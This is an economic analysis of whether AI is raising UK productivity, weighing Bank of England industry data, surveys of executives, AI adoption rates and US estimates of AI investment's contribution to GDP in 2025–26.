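It also raises the baseline for judging any AI effect. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, put growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 at 1.3% a year, up from the previous estimate of 0.7%. Productivity has grown by 8.8% since 2019, or about 1.2% a year, which is no faster than in the decade before. The pandemic and the energy shock of 2022 held it back. Growth in the latest year was much stronger, at 2.5%, but that looks less remarkable beside 1.3% than beside 0.7%. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, warn against mixing the two series for this reason.

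The ONS plans to publish industry figures on the new basis on 4 March 2027. Until then, studies of individual industries have to use older data on hours or jobs. Those data are also affected by improvements the ONS has made to the Labour Force Survey since January 2024, which mean the survey now finds more people in work (ONS, *Productivity flash estimate and overview, UK*, August 2026). Some of the recent growth in employment on that measure comes from better counting, which makes productivity growth look too low. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) estimated from administrative data that productivity rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.3% using the survey.

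### Batten's comparison of industries

In the August post on Bank Underground, Bank of England economist Sandra Batten looked for signs of AI in the industry data. Batten compared each industry's average contribution to annual growth in output per hour in 2023–25, after generative AI arrived, with its average in 2010–19.

The computer programming industry's contribution to productivity growth rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points a year. If the industry makes up 3% to 4% of GDP, its own productivity growth rose from about 0.3% to about 3% a year. Batten correctly describes the increase as tenfold, but that ratio overstates its importance because the starting point was so close to zero. The increase of 0.09 points is a better guide. Information services, which include data processing and cloud computing, went from reducing productivity growth to adding 0.06 points. Together the two industries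 added 0.16 points a year in 2023–25.

The wider information and communication sector contributed more than any other sector in 2023–25, but less than it had in 2010–19. Batten attributes the earlier strength mainly to telecoms. Mobile coverage and broadband speeds improved greatly in that decade, and the ONS counts better quality as extra output. Batten therefore left telecoms out of the detailed comparison, which makes sense in a study of AI but also excludes the part of the sector that slowed down.

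Administrative and support services made the second-largest contribution of any sector, and the largest among those that use AI rather than produce it. Most of that contribution came from office administration and business services, which had reduced productivity growth in the 2010s. Batten considers this work highly exposed to automation by AI, so the improvement may be an early gain from adoption. Manufacturing also contributed.

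Finance, a large industry and a heavy user of AI, did not fit the pattern because its contribution was negative. Batten suggests that the data may mismeasure its output, or that other problems outweighed any gains from AI. The second explanation has good support. *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* (Pittaway and Hunsaker, 2026), a report from the Resolution Foundation think tank, notes that the output of finance and insurance fell by 8.3% over 2023 and 2024, then grew by only 0.2% in 2025.

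Batten's period covers all of that fall, and AI is an unlikely cause of it, so the result for finance is poor evidence that AI doesn't work. It shows how easily other forces can hide an AI effect. Finance took 0.7 percentage points a year off productivity growth in the two years to mid-2024, according to Pittaway and Hunsaker's figures. That is more than four times what Batten's two AI-producing industries added.

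The study also ends in 2025, before the rapid sales growth in computer programming in 2026. Its latest figures are still based on turnover, so the gains it reports will shrink if AI companies' costs turn out to have risen faster than their sales.

### The link with AI adoption

Batten then looked at a wider range of industries, comparing the change in each one's contribution between the two periods with the share of its firms that had used any form of AI by December 2025. Industries with higher adoption tended to have larger increases. The fitted line predicts that an industry's contribution rose if more than about 13% of its firms had used AI, and fell if fewer had.

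The link between adoption and the change in contributions has a p-value of 0.065. If there were no link, random differences between industries would still produce a slope at least this steep about 6.5% of the time. The result narrowly misses the 5% threshold that researchers usually use. The p-value does not mean that there is a 93.5% chance that AI raised productivity.

The R-squared is 0.10, so differences in adoption account for about 10% of the variation between industries. The other 90% comes from other factors and errors in the data.

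In a standard regression, these two statistics imply that Batten had about 34 industries. With so few, one or two unusual ones can noticeably change the slope. Computer programming may be one of them, since it uses AI heavily and its contribution rose sharply. But the industry also sells AI, so if Batten included it, part of the slope reflects the production of AI. In that case, leaving out the AI-producing industries would better test the gains from using AI.

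Even a much stronger correlation would not show that AI raised productivity. Thriving industries have more money to spend on new software, so higher productivity may have led to adoption. Batten measured adoption at the end of the period, so this is harder to rule out. Industries that employ many graduates may both adopt AI early and do well for other reasons. An industry average also doesn't show which firms improved. If 40% of an industry's firms use AI, the gains could all have come from the other 60%.

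The study also measures each industry's contribution, so a small improvement in a large industry can count for more than a big improvement in a small one, even if AI helped the small one more. Batten calls the result a correlation and does not claim causation.

### The precedent of the computing boom

Batten uses history to interpret the figures. Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they spread to most industries, keep improving and make other inventions easier. Batten argues that in the computing boom, productivity rose first in the industries that made chips, computers and software, and later in those that used them most. On this view, today's gains at computer programming firms would be the first stage of a similar process.

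The second stage mattered more. *United Kingdom Selected Issues* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund, reports that most of the gains came from industries such as distribution, finance and business services. The producers were too small to lift the whole economy alone.

Users gain later because they must change how they work after buying the technology. A retailer that put computers in its warehouses in the 1990s also had to redesign its ordering, retrain its staff and renegotiate with its suppliers. *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology*, a study of American industries, found results consistent with a long delay of this kind. Productivity may fall at first, because the hours that staff spend reorganising and learning produce nothing to sell.

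The two stages overlapped, however. Stiroh, in *Information technology and the U.S. productivity revival*, found that both producing and using computers contributed to American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Productivity gains were significantly larger in the industries that relied most on information technology. If AI follows that precedent, productivity should start to grow faster in the industries that use it most than in others while its producers are still booming.

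The precedent is hard to test at this stage because, given the expected delay, it is consistent with almost any result. Rising productivity in an industry that uses AI heavily could mean that the gains have begun, while falling productivity, as in finance, could mean that the industry is still reorganising.

Some findings would count against the view that AI raises productivity first among its producers and then among its users. Fuller accounts could show that AI producers' costs had risen in line with their sales, which would mean the first stage never happened. Productivity in industries that barely use AI could also keep growing as fast as in industries that use it heavily for several more years. The strongest evidence against the view would be a boom among producers that faded without any gains among users, since AI would then have been a temporary source of sales.

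The effect may also be too small to see for some time. Bellon and colleagues cite estimates that AI could add 0.1% to 0.5% a year to UK total factor productivity, the growth in output that doesn't come from extra labour or capital. Annual growth in output per hour has varied by more than that in the past five quarters, from 1.5% to 4.1%.

The first stage is also hard to observe in the UK. The country's AI businesses mostly provide cloud services and build applications on models developed elsewhere, so much of the early gain may go to foreign producers.

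### Other explanations for the recovery

The accountancy and consulting firm RSM thinks the evidence for an AI-driven recovery is weak. RSM UK's *The Week Ahead* (2026) points out that productivity in the IT sector grew significantly faster in the two years before the pandemic than in 2024–26. If AI were behind the recent growth, it should have pushed productivity above its old trend. Finance, professional services and administration should also be among the first to benefit, yet their productivity grew more slowly than that of hospitality and transport. RSM adds that firms would have had to adopt ChatGPT, released in late 2022, impossibly quickly for it to raise national productivity by 2025.

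RSM's explanation is that firms hired too many people after the pandemic and have since made better use of them. Suppose a haulage company has work for 100 drivers but keeps 110, because it fears it couldn't replace any it let go. If orders rise by 10%, the same 110 drivers can handle them, and output per driver rises by 10% without any new technology. The national figures are consistent with this. Between 2022 and 2024, employment rose by 2.6% and output by 1.7%. Since then, employment has risen by only 0.5% and output by about 2.8%.

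Pittaway and Hunsaker estimate that output per hour fell by 0.7% a year in the two years to mid-2024 and rose by 1.1% a year in the next two. They agree that slower growth in hours explains most of the change, and attribute about three-quarters of the turnaround to it and the rest to faster GDP growth.

But they doubt that the business cycle is the cause. They calculate from the relationship between hours and productivity since 1972 that the slowdown in hours would normally have raised productivity growth by 0.3 points, only a sixth of the improvement.

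Pittaway and Hunsaker also tested and rejected several other explanations. Too few workers have moved to more productive sectors to matter. Firms have not given workers much more equipment either, since total investment was 19% of GDP in both 2023 and 2025. That leaves a rise in total factor productivity with no obvious source. They think it is too early to credit AI, partly because few firms use it extensively.

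The Bank of England considered three explanations in its November report. It judged that much of the recovery came from firms reducing the surplus staff they had kept during the labour shortage of 2022–23. Increases in the minimum wage and in employers' national insurance may also have contributed by reducing the number of low-paid jobs. These jobs tend to have low measured productivity, so losing them raises the average even if productivity in the remaining jobs is unchanged.

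The Bank found evidence of only a modest effect from AI. Using firms' own estimates, it put AI's contribution at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth since early 2024. It estimates that output per worker has recently grown by about 1.5% a year, half a percentage point above its assumed trend of 1%. On these figures, AI would account for between a fifth and two-fifths of the growth above trend.

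The same estimate, a contribution of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, is equivalent to roughly 0.03 to 0.05 points a quarter. If firms had used all of it to produce more, rather than to cut hours, the use of AI would have accounted for at most about 0.05 points of the third quarter's 0.7% GDP growth.

### Disagreements about facts and about interpretation

Much of the argument about IT is about which years and industries to compare.

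| Source | What it compares | Before the pandemic | Recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Underground | Computer programming's contribution to growth in output per hour | 0.01 points a year (2010–19) | 0.10 points a year (2023–25) |
| Pittaway and Hunsaker | Information and communication's contribution to growth in output per job | 0.4 points a year (2016–19) | 0.5 points a year (two years to mid-2026) |
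| RSM UK | Productivity growth in the IT sector | Significantly faster (two years before the pandemic) | Slower (2024–26) |
| Bank of England | Growth in output per job in information and communication | Average | Higher than in the preceding years, but not above the pre-pandemic average |

These findings are compatible. Batten's baseline is a decade in which computer programming added little to productivity, while RSM's is two strong years at the end of that decade. Batten also isolates the industry most closely linked to AI, while the others look at the whole sector. The ONS estimated in August that information and communication had added 2.8 points to output per hour between 2019 and early 2026, more than any other sector. That is about 0.4 points a year, the same as Pittaway and Hunsaker's figure for 2016–19. Because the sector contributed strongly to productivity growth long before generative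 AI, only the increase in its contribution can be evidence of an AI effect. That increase is about 0.1 points a year on the sector-wide figures.

Analysts also agree that the recovery is broad. Pittaway and Hunsaker found that 12 of 19 sectors contributed to it, and RSM found falling productivity in only four. The Bank sees this breadth as a sign of the business cycle, which tends to affect most industries in the same way, while Pittaway and Hunsaker see a general improvement that they can't yet explain. Both interpretations suggest a small role for AI, because its effects should be larger in some industries than in others.

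The dispute about surplus staff is more factual, because it is about how much productivity rises when firms stop hiring. Pittaway and Hunsaker's estimate of a sixth is an average over nearly half a century, and few periods in it had a labour shortage like that of 2022–23. The Bank's regional contacts reported at the time that many firms were keeping staff they didn't strictly need. The estimate may therefore understate the effect this time.

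Later data should help to test the Bank's explanation that productivity has risen because firms are absorbing surplus staff, since they can do this only once. Some of the Bank's contacts say they have already cut their headcount as far as they can, and the Bank expects productivity growth to fall back towards 1%. But annual growth in output per worker rose from 1.6% to 2.0% in the third quarter. One quarter is too little to reject the Bank's explanation, but it would be hard to attribute another year of similar growth to surplus staff.

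The evidence on low-paid jobs also conflicts. Pittaway and Hunsaker found that employment in occupations paying below the median grew by 3.4% in the year to April 2025, against 1.4% in better-paid ones. The Bank's explanation requires the opposite. But their data end in the month when the higher wage and tax costs took effect. Du (2026), in *The boom in the denominator*, reports that employment in accommodation and food services fell by 2.8% in the year to July 2026, compared with 0.3% across the economy.

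Even so, the extra job losses in hospitality probably have only a small effect on average productivity. Hospitality provides 6.6% of employee jobs, so these losses amount to less than 0.2% of all jobs. If those workers produced half as much as the average worker, losing them would raise average productivity by less than 0.1%.

AI and surplus staff are harder to tell apart, because both allow output to grow while hiring stalls. The Bank's contacts say that AI has made firms less likely to hire or to replace people who leave, but not much more likely to dismiss staff. The best clue is which industries have become more productive. The Bank found a pickup in retail and hospitality, which are less exposed to AI, as well as in information and communication. Robert Wood of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics said that few British businesses reported needing fewer staff because of AI, except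 in a few roles such as junior software developers (Milliken, 2026, *UK productivity showing sustained improvement, economists say*).

Du raises a problem that affects all these studies. If a badly run restaurant closes and a better one hires its staff, hospitality's share of jobs stays the same and its output per job rises, although no restaurant has improved. In industry data, this looks the same as restaurants becoming more efficient, whether through AI or anything else. It may be happening on a large scale, since 14% of UK firms closed in 2024 while new firms amounted to 12.6%. The industry figures due in March 2027 will measure hours better but will have the same problem. Researchers need data on individual firms to find out whether the firms that use AI are the ones that improved.

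## Evidence from surveys of firms

The Bank of England's estimate that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth is based on answers from the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly online survey of UK executives. The Bank set up the panel in 2016 and runs it with King's College London and the University of Nottingham, according to the Bank's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026).

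*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) says the panel's recruiters choose firms at random from those with at least 10 employees, then telephone to confirm who the executive is. It also reports that more than 90% of respondents are chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers, and that none are paid to take part. The July 2026 survey, open from the 3rd to the 17th, drew 1,982 responses (Bank of England, 2026).

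The panel is a better source on AI than most because its regular questions are about prices, wages and sales, so executives are unlikely to join out of enthusiasm for the technology. They also know their businesses well, and their forecasts of their own sales and employment have generally been close to what happened a year later.

### How the answers become an average

The researchers asked executives how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. Executives chose from five answers: a large gain (more than 5%), a small gain (less than 5%), no effect, a small loss or a large loss. The researchers counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, and gave more weight to firms with more employees.

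In the survey round from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% of UK firms reported no effect. The invented answers below use the same share and show how the remaining firms' answers produce an average.

| Answer | Share of firms (%) | Value assigned (%) | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 1 | +7.5 | +0.075 |
| Small gain | 9 | +2.5 | +0.225 |
| No effect | 89 | 0 | 0 |
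| Small loss | 1 | −2.5 | −0.025 |
| **Average** | | | **+0.275** |

The real UK average was between 0.24% and 0.29%, but it depends heavily on the assigned values. In the example, the average would be about 0.16% if a typical small effect were 1% instead of 2.5%, and about 0.40% if it were 4%.

The "no effect" answers matter even more, because an executive whose firm had gained 0.3% would probably not notice the gain or would think it too small to mention. If every firm that answered "no effect" had gained 0.3%, the true average would be about twice the reported one.

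### From 0.5% to 0.1–0.2 points a year

In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England put the firms' estimate at around 0.5% over three years. That averages 0.17 percentage points a year, which the Bank gives as a range of 0.1 to 0.2 points since early 2024. The range reflects rounding and timing, but not the possibility that executives have misjudged the effect.

The estimate has risen quickly. The Bank does not date the answers behind the 0.5%, but Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their questions between May and July 2026, so the answers probably come from that round. The table compares the rounds. Its last row converts the Bank's annual figures for the future into three-year totals, and the output column adds together the expected changes in productivity and employment.

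| When firms answered | Reported effect on productivity, past three years (%) | Expected effect on productivity, next three years (%) | Expected effect on employment, next three years (%) | Implied effect on output, next three years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | – | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 0.24–0.29 | 1.9 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| Probably May–July 2026 | about 0.5 | about 2.7 | about −1.35 | about 1.35 |

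If the dates are right, firms' estimate of the gain so far almost doubled in about six months. Few firms used generative AI at the start of either three-year period, so the later estimate can have left out hardly any earlier gains. Taken literally, the increase of about 0.2 points is the gain from the latest half-year, or about 0.1 points a quarter. Spreading the total gain evenly over the three years gives only 0.04 points a quarter.

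This would make AI use a more noticeable part of recent growth, though still a small part of the 0.7% in the third quarter. But executives may have become readier to credit AI with improvements as they heard more about it. Another survey round would help show whether the gains are really speeding up.

### What firms expect, and what it means for jobs

Looking three years ahead, firms think AI will raise their annual productivity growth by about 0.9 percentage points. According to the Bank of England, roughly half of this would come from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth.

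Only the output half raises GDP directly. It amounts to about 0.45 points a year, or 0.11 a quarter, slightly less than the whole computer programming industry probably contributed in the third quarter of 2026. GDP would rise more if the people these firms don't hire found work elsewhere.

Firms now expect a larger share of their productivity gains to come from higher output. In the winter round, they expected productivity to rise by 1.9% and employment to fall by 1.4%, so nearly three-quarters of the gain would have come from employing fewer people. Their expectations for employment have barely changed since then, and almost all the extra productivity they now expect would come from producing more. If they are right, this is more encouraging for GDP.

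So far, firms report almost no effect on jobs. In the winter round, 89% of UK firms said AI had not changed their employment over three years, and the average effect was a fall of 0.14%. In November, the Bank still described the effect as close to zero.

A change in employment caused by AI would show first in hiring. In January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the UK firms that expected AI to reduce their employment how the reduction would happen. The firms expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. This fits the reports from the Bank's regional contacts, and it means job losses caused by AI would be hard to see in redundancy figures.

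Firms in accommodation and food expected AI to cut their employment by 1.8%, one of the largest falls of any sector, yet they expected much smaller productivity gains than firms in office-based sectors. These forecasts look odd because, unless productivity rose by at least 1.8%, AI would leave the firms producing less than they otherwise would. A restaurant would seem to have little reason to adopt a technology that shrank its business. Some executives may have attributed to AI job cuts they planned because of higher wages and taxes.

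### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of AI adoption in the UK range from less than a tenth of firms to almost three-quarters, partly because they were made at different times and adoption is rising fast. Yotzov and colleagues found that 71% of UK firms in the Decision Maker Panel used AI in the winter of 2025–26, up from 61% in early 2025. They also list earlier results from the ONS's Management and Expectations Survey, the Institute of Directors, and a survey by the London School of Economics (LSE) and the Confederation of British Industry (CBI).

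The government's survey also shows a steep rise in AI adoption. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that adoption doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%.

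| Survey | Date | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Management and Expectations Survey | 2023 | 9 |
| LSE and CBI (firms that had invested specifically in AI) | By 2024 | 25 |
| Institute of Directors | 2025 | 49 |
| Government survey, first round | Early 2025 | 16 |
| Government survey, second round | January–April 2026 | 32 |
| Decision Maker Panel | February–April 2025 | 61 |
| Decision Maker Panel | November 2025–January 2026 | 71 |

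The panel and the government survey produced very different figures at about the same time, partly because of firm size. The panel leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, which are the great majority of UK businesses, and weights its results by employment. Suppose an economy has one firm with 910 employees, which uses AI, and nine firms with 10 employees each, which don't. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. Both figures are correct, but the second is usually more relevant to GDP because large firms produce more.

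The ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey shows how much adoption varies with size. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, used it to calculate these rates for 2025:

| Number of employees | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 24.3 |
| 10–49 | 27.2 |
| 50–99 | 35.6 |
| 100–249 | 38.2 |
| 250 or more | 44.4 |

Even among the largest firms, adoption on the ONS measure was well below the panel's 61% for early 2025, so firm size can't fully explain the gap. The wording of the question probably matters too. The panel gives executives a list of technologies that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning for processing data, and tools that generate text and images. A finance director who would answer "no" to a general question about AI may recognise something on the list that their firm uses.

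Adoption also varies by industry. In the government survey, 45% of real estate firms used AI, the second-highest rate of any industry, according to Ingham. In the Decision Maker Panel, the highest rates were in finance and insurance, and in professional and scientific services.

### Why "uses AI" says little about how much

Although 71% of firms use AI, 89% report no effect on productivity. Both figures can be true because adoption rates don't measure how much a firm uses AI. An estate agent who uses a chatbot to tidy up property descriptions counts the same as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI, although the estate agent may save a few minutes a week and the insurer may need far fewer staff for each claim.

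Executives' own use of AI gives some idea of how intensively firms use it. Yotzov and colleagues found that the UK executives they surveyed used AI for an average of 1.4 hours a week in the winter round, up from 0.9 hours in early 2025. The share who didn't use it at all fell from 45% to 25%.

In a 40-hour week, 1.4 hours is 3.5% of working time. If all employees used AI that much, and it made them 15% more productive while they used it, their output would rise by about 0.5% (3.5% × 15%), which matches the firms' latest estimate of the gain. The 15% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a gain of 0.5% is plausible at this level of use and a gain of 5% is not.

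AI's effect on productivity could keep growing after adoption stops rising, because firms that already count as users can use AI for more of their work. For the same reason, the doubling of adoption in the government survey doesn't mean that the economic effect doubled.

### A two-speed economy

The gap between large and small firms may extend to investment. On the day of the GDP release, Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce warned of "an emerging two-speed economy", in which a few larger firms and sectors invest and drive growth while most smaller firms have stopped investing, Xinhua reported.

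Morrison more likely meant that most small firms had stopped increasing their investment than that they had stopped investing. If they had stopped investing, total business investment would probably have fallen instead of rising by 0.4%. A plumbing firm that replaces one van a year, as it always has, is investing but adds nothing to growth.

Alpesh Paleja, commenting for the Confederation of British Industry, said activity was more subdued outside information and communication and professional services. His comment describes an economy divided more by industry than by firm size. The ONS figures only partly support this, since administrative and support services grew faster than either sector he named. Neither group gave survey figures with its comments in Xinhua's report, so the comments are best treated as informed impressions of what members were saying.

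A two-speed economy could help explain why business surveys were much weaker than the official figures. The Bank of England combines such surveys with reports from its regional contacts to estimate GDP growth. For the third quarter, this method gave an estimate of only 0.2%, against the ONS's 0.7%.

Many business surveys record only whether each firm's activity has risen or fallen, so they can miss rapid growth in a few large firms. If five firms out of 100 produce 30% of output and grow by 4%, while the other 95 don't grow, total output rises by 1.2% but only 5% of firms report growth. These surveys will therefore understate the contribution of AI work if it is concentrated in a few fast-growing firms.

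The surveys could also be right and the official figure too high. Before the ONS's adjustments, the spending and income data showed growth of 0.3% to 0.4%, much closer to the surveys than to the official 0.7%.

AI could widen the gap between firms. In the Decision Maker Panel, larger firms were more likely to use AI and expected bigger productivity gains from it. Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (3 December 2026) described British Chambers of Commerce research that found businesses were saving staff time with AI. The group called for more government support because smaller firms faced financial, technical and workforce barriers. Coyle and colleagues found that adopting AI is more closely linked to the quality of a firm's management and organisation than adopting other technologies is. Funding may therefore not be enough, because it can't easily improve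 how a firm is run.

### How far to trust executives' estimates

An executive can see that sales per employee have risen by 4%, but not what would have happened without AI. A new product, a competitor's closure or a good year for the industry could also explain the rise. To answer the panel's question, the executive has to guess how much difference AI made, and nobody can check that guess against company accounts or tax returns. The panel's good record in forecasting sales and employment is therefore only limited reassurance about its estimates for AI.

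Yotzov and colleagues found that UK firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to be using AI. Unlike industry data, this links AI use to productivity at the level of the firm. But it doesn't show that AI caused the faster growth, because well-run firms tend both to grow faster and to adopt new technology sooner. A better test would be to follow similar firms from before they adopted AI, or to give some of them access to it at random.

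Sales per employee can also exaggerate the gain, because it doesn't subtract what a firm pays for AI. Suppose a company with 100 employees has sales of £10 million and value added of £6 million. It replaces two employees who cost £80,000 in total with an AI service that costs the same, and its sales don't change.

| | Before | After | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 98 | −2.0 |
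| Sales per employee | £100,000 | £102,041 | +2.0 |
| Value added | £6,000,000 | £5,920,000 | −1.3 |
| Value added per employee | £60,000 | £60,408 | +0.7 |

The executive could truthfully report a 2% gain, but the company's productivity in the national accounts would eventually rise by only 0.7%. The company would be no more profitable, because it would have replaced one cost with an equal one.

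Non-response is a smaller worry for the panel than for surveys that are openly about AI, which may attract people with strong views on it. But executives who are too busy to answer may run different kinds of firms from those who do answer. The panel also can't cover firms that don't exist yet, and some of the gains and many of the new jobs will be in those firms if new companies built around AI take business from older ones.

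Firms' forecasts deserve more caution than their reports of past gains. Early in 2025, firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.5% over three years. At an even pace, they would have gained about 0.6% by the middle of 2026. The latest estimate is a gain of about 0.5% over the past three years, and most of that period came before the forecast. Firms were therefore slightly behind their expectations, even if the whole gain came after the forecast. They have nevertheless raised their forecasts twice. They may be right, since AI is improving quickly and reorganising a business takes time.

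People's positions in a firm also seem to affect what they expect. In the United States, where the researchers asked employees the same questions, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while employees expected AI to increase it by 0.5%.

### A fifth of growth and a tenth of a point

The Bank of England attributed just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026 to new AI-related activity, which it measured from the above-trend output of publishing, computer programming and information services. In the same report, it estimated that AI had added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly a tenth of the recent 1.5% annual growth in output per worker.

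The first estimate covers the supply of AI and the second covers the effect of using it.

| | Supply of AI | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the Bank measured | Extra output of industries that develop and install AI | Effect of AI on sales per employee in firms of all kinds |
| Where the data came from | ONS output figures | Executives' own estimates |
| Period | Since the start of 2026 | Since early 2024 |
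| Size, in percentage points a year | About 0.4 of GDP growth | 0.1–0.2 of productivity growth |

The 0.4 points in the table is the contribution of about 0.2 points in the first half of 2026, converted to an annual rate.

When a consultancy builds an AI claims system for an insurer, the consultancy's output rises during the work, but the insurer gains only later, and only if the system works well. The output of firms that supply AI can therefore grow rapidly while the measured gains among firms that use it remain small.

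Adding the two estimates together would be wrong. The consultancy's programmers may use AI to write code faster, so the same extra output could appear in both. Also, only part of the productivity gain adds to GDP.

The estimates would be hard to reconcile only if the difference between them lasted. Companies buy AI systems because they expect to earn or save more than the systems cost. If AI sales kept growing quickly for several more years and customers still reported gains of only a tenth of a percentage point, either the customers would be wasting their money or the surveys would be missing most of the benefit.

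## Comparison with the United States and other large economies

In the third quarter of 2026, the UK grew faster than every other member of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, except the United States. After the ONS published its comparison on 12 November, the US government raised its estimate of growth from an annualised 3.4% to 4.3%, or about 1.1% for the quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Japan's figures, also published after the comparison, showed that its GDP fell by 0.02%, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Q3 real GDP shrinks 0.1 pct* (2026).

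The first column of the table shows the ONS's original figures. The four-quarter rates include the later data for the US and Japan. Except for the UK's 1.9%, these rates are sums of rounded quarterly rates, so they could be wrong by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

| Country | GDP, Q3 2026 (%) | GDP, four quarters to Q3 2026 (%) | GDP per head, four quarters to Q2 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
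| UK | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Canada | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Italy | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| France | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Japan | not available | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The UK also came second over four quarters, so its position does not depend on one good quarter. But its lead over its neighbours is recent. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, UK GDP grew by about 0.8%, less than France's (1.1%) or Italy's (1.0%).

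### AI investment and US growth

The American investment boom is much clearer in official data than the British one. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first US estimate for the quarter, business investment rose at an annualised rate of 12.7% and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. These rates equal about 3.0% and 8.3% in the quarter, compared with 0.4% for UK business investment.

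Economists disagree widely about how much AI investment adds to US growth. Gizmodo reported two estimates for 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the whole year. Part of the gap arises because Furman's figure includes equipment made abroad and is a share of growth in a period when the rest of the economy was weak.

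Later estimates differ in what they count as AI investment and which imports they subtract:

- **St. Louis Fed.** Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, added up the contributions of investment categories linked to AI and did not subtract imports. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, gives their result.
- **Federal Reserve Board.** Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, counted software, data centres, power infrastructure and computing equipment, then subtracted net imports of computers and their parts. Their figures appear in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).
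- **ING.** Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, counted computers, software and data centres, and subtracted net imports of computers and semiconductors after adjusting them for price rises.
- **Econbrowser.** This economics blog compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).
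- **Morningstar.** The investment research firm estimated the contribution as officially measured in *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*.

The table gives contributions to annual or annualised growth, in percentage points, which are about four times as large as quarterly contributions.

| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
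|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | – | about 0 |
| Morningstar | 2025 | – | 0.4 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Knightley | Year to Q2 2026 | about 1.0 | about 0.8 |
| Econbrowser | Q3 2026 | – | about 0 |

Knightley gives shares of growth (44% before imports and 36% after), which the table converts using growth of 2.3% over the year.

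The gap between the two columns is large because America buys most of its AI hardware from abroad, and imports cancel out in GDP, as they do in the UK. AI-related products made up 23% of US goods and other imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited by Axios. Imports cancelled about four-fifths of the gross contribution in late 2025, but less than two-fifths in early 2026.

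The net figures also depend on which imports are subtracted. Computer hardware makes up only about half of the AI-related imports in Waugh's figures, and the rest includes networking gear, electrical equipment and cooling systems. Soto and colleagues subtracted only computers and parts, so their net figures may still include a good deal of foreign equipment. Subtracting all semiconductors would remove too much, since some of them go into cars and phones.

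The best available comparison for the third quarter of 2026 is Econbrowser's, which uses the revised data. AI-related investment and AI-related imports were both revised up, and their effects on growth roughly cancelled out. AI spending was unusually strong that quarter but therefore made little direct difference to US GDP growth, though the comparison leaves out the building of data centres and power stations. James Hamilton found in an earlier Econbrowser post, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), that the main change from the second quarter was a rise in stocks of unsold goods.

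Official statistics may also miss some of the benefit. Goldman Sachs economists estimated from company revenues, adjusted for prices and imports, that AI had raised US output by $160 billion since 2022, of which measured GDP captured only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025). The full amount is equal to about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, and the measured part to about 0.1. Morningstar would raise its own estimate for 2025 from 0.4 to 0.6 points to correct for undermeasurement.

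### What would have happened without the boom

All these estimates add up spending. They can't show how much the economy would have grown without the data centres, because some of the builders, electricians and money would have gone to other projects.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, addressed that problem by running the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the boom. Furman started from spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–22 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that imports made up 75% of it, with shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. That leaves domestic production equal to about 0.3% of GDP.

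The model then allows for extra household income and for higher interest rates, which discourage housebuilding. In the simulation, GDP was about 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the boom. That is between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points of growth a year over a little more than two years, far below most of the estimates that simply add up spending.

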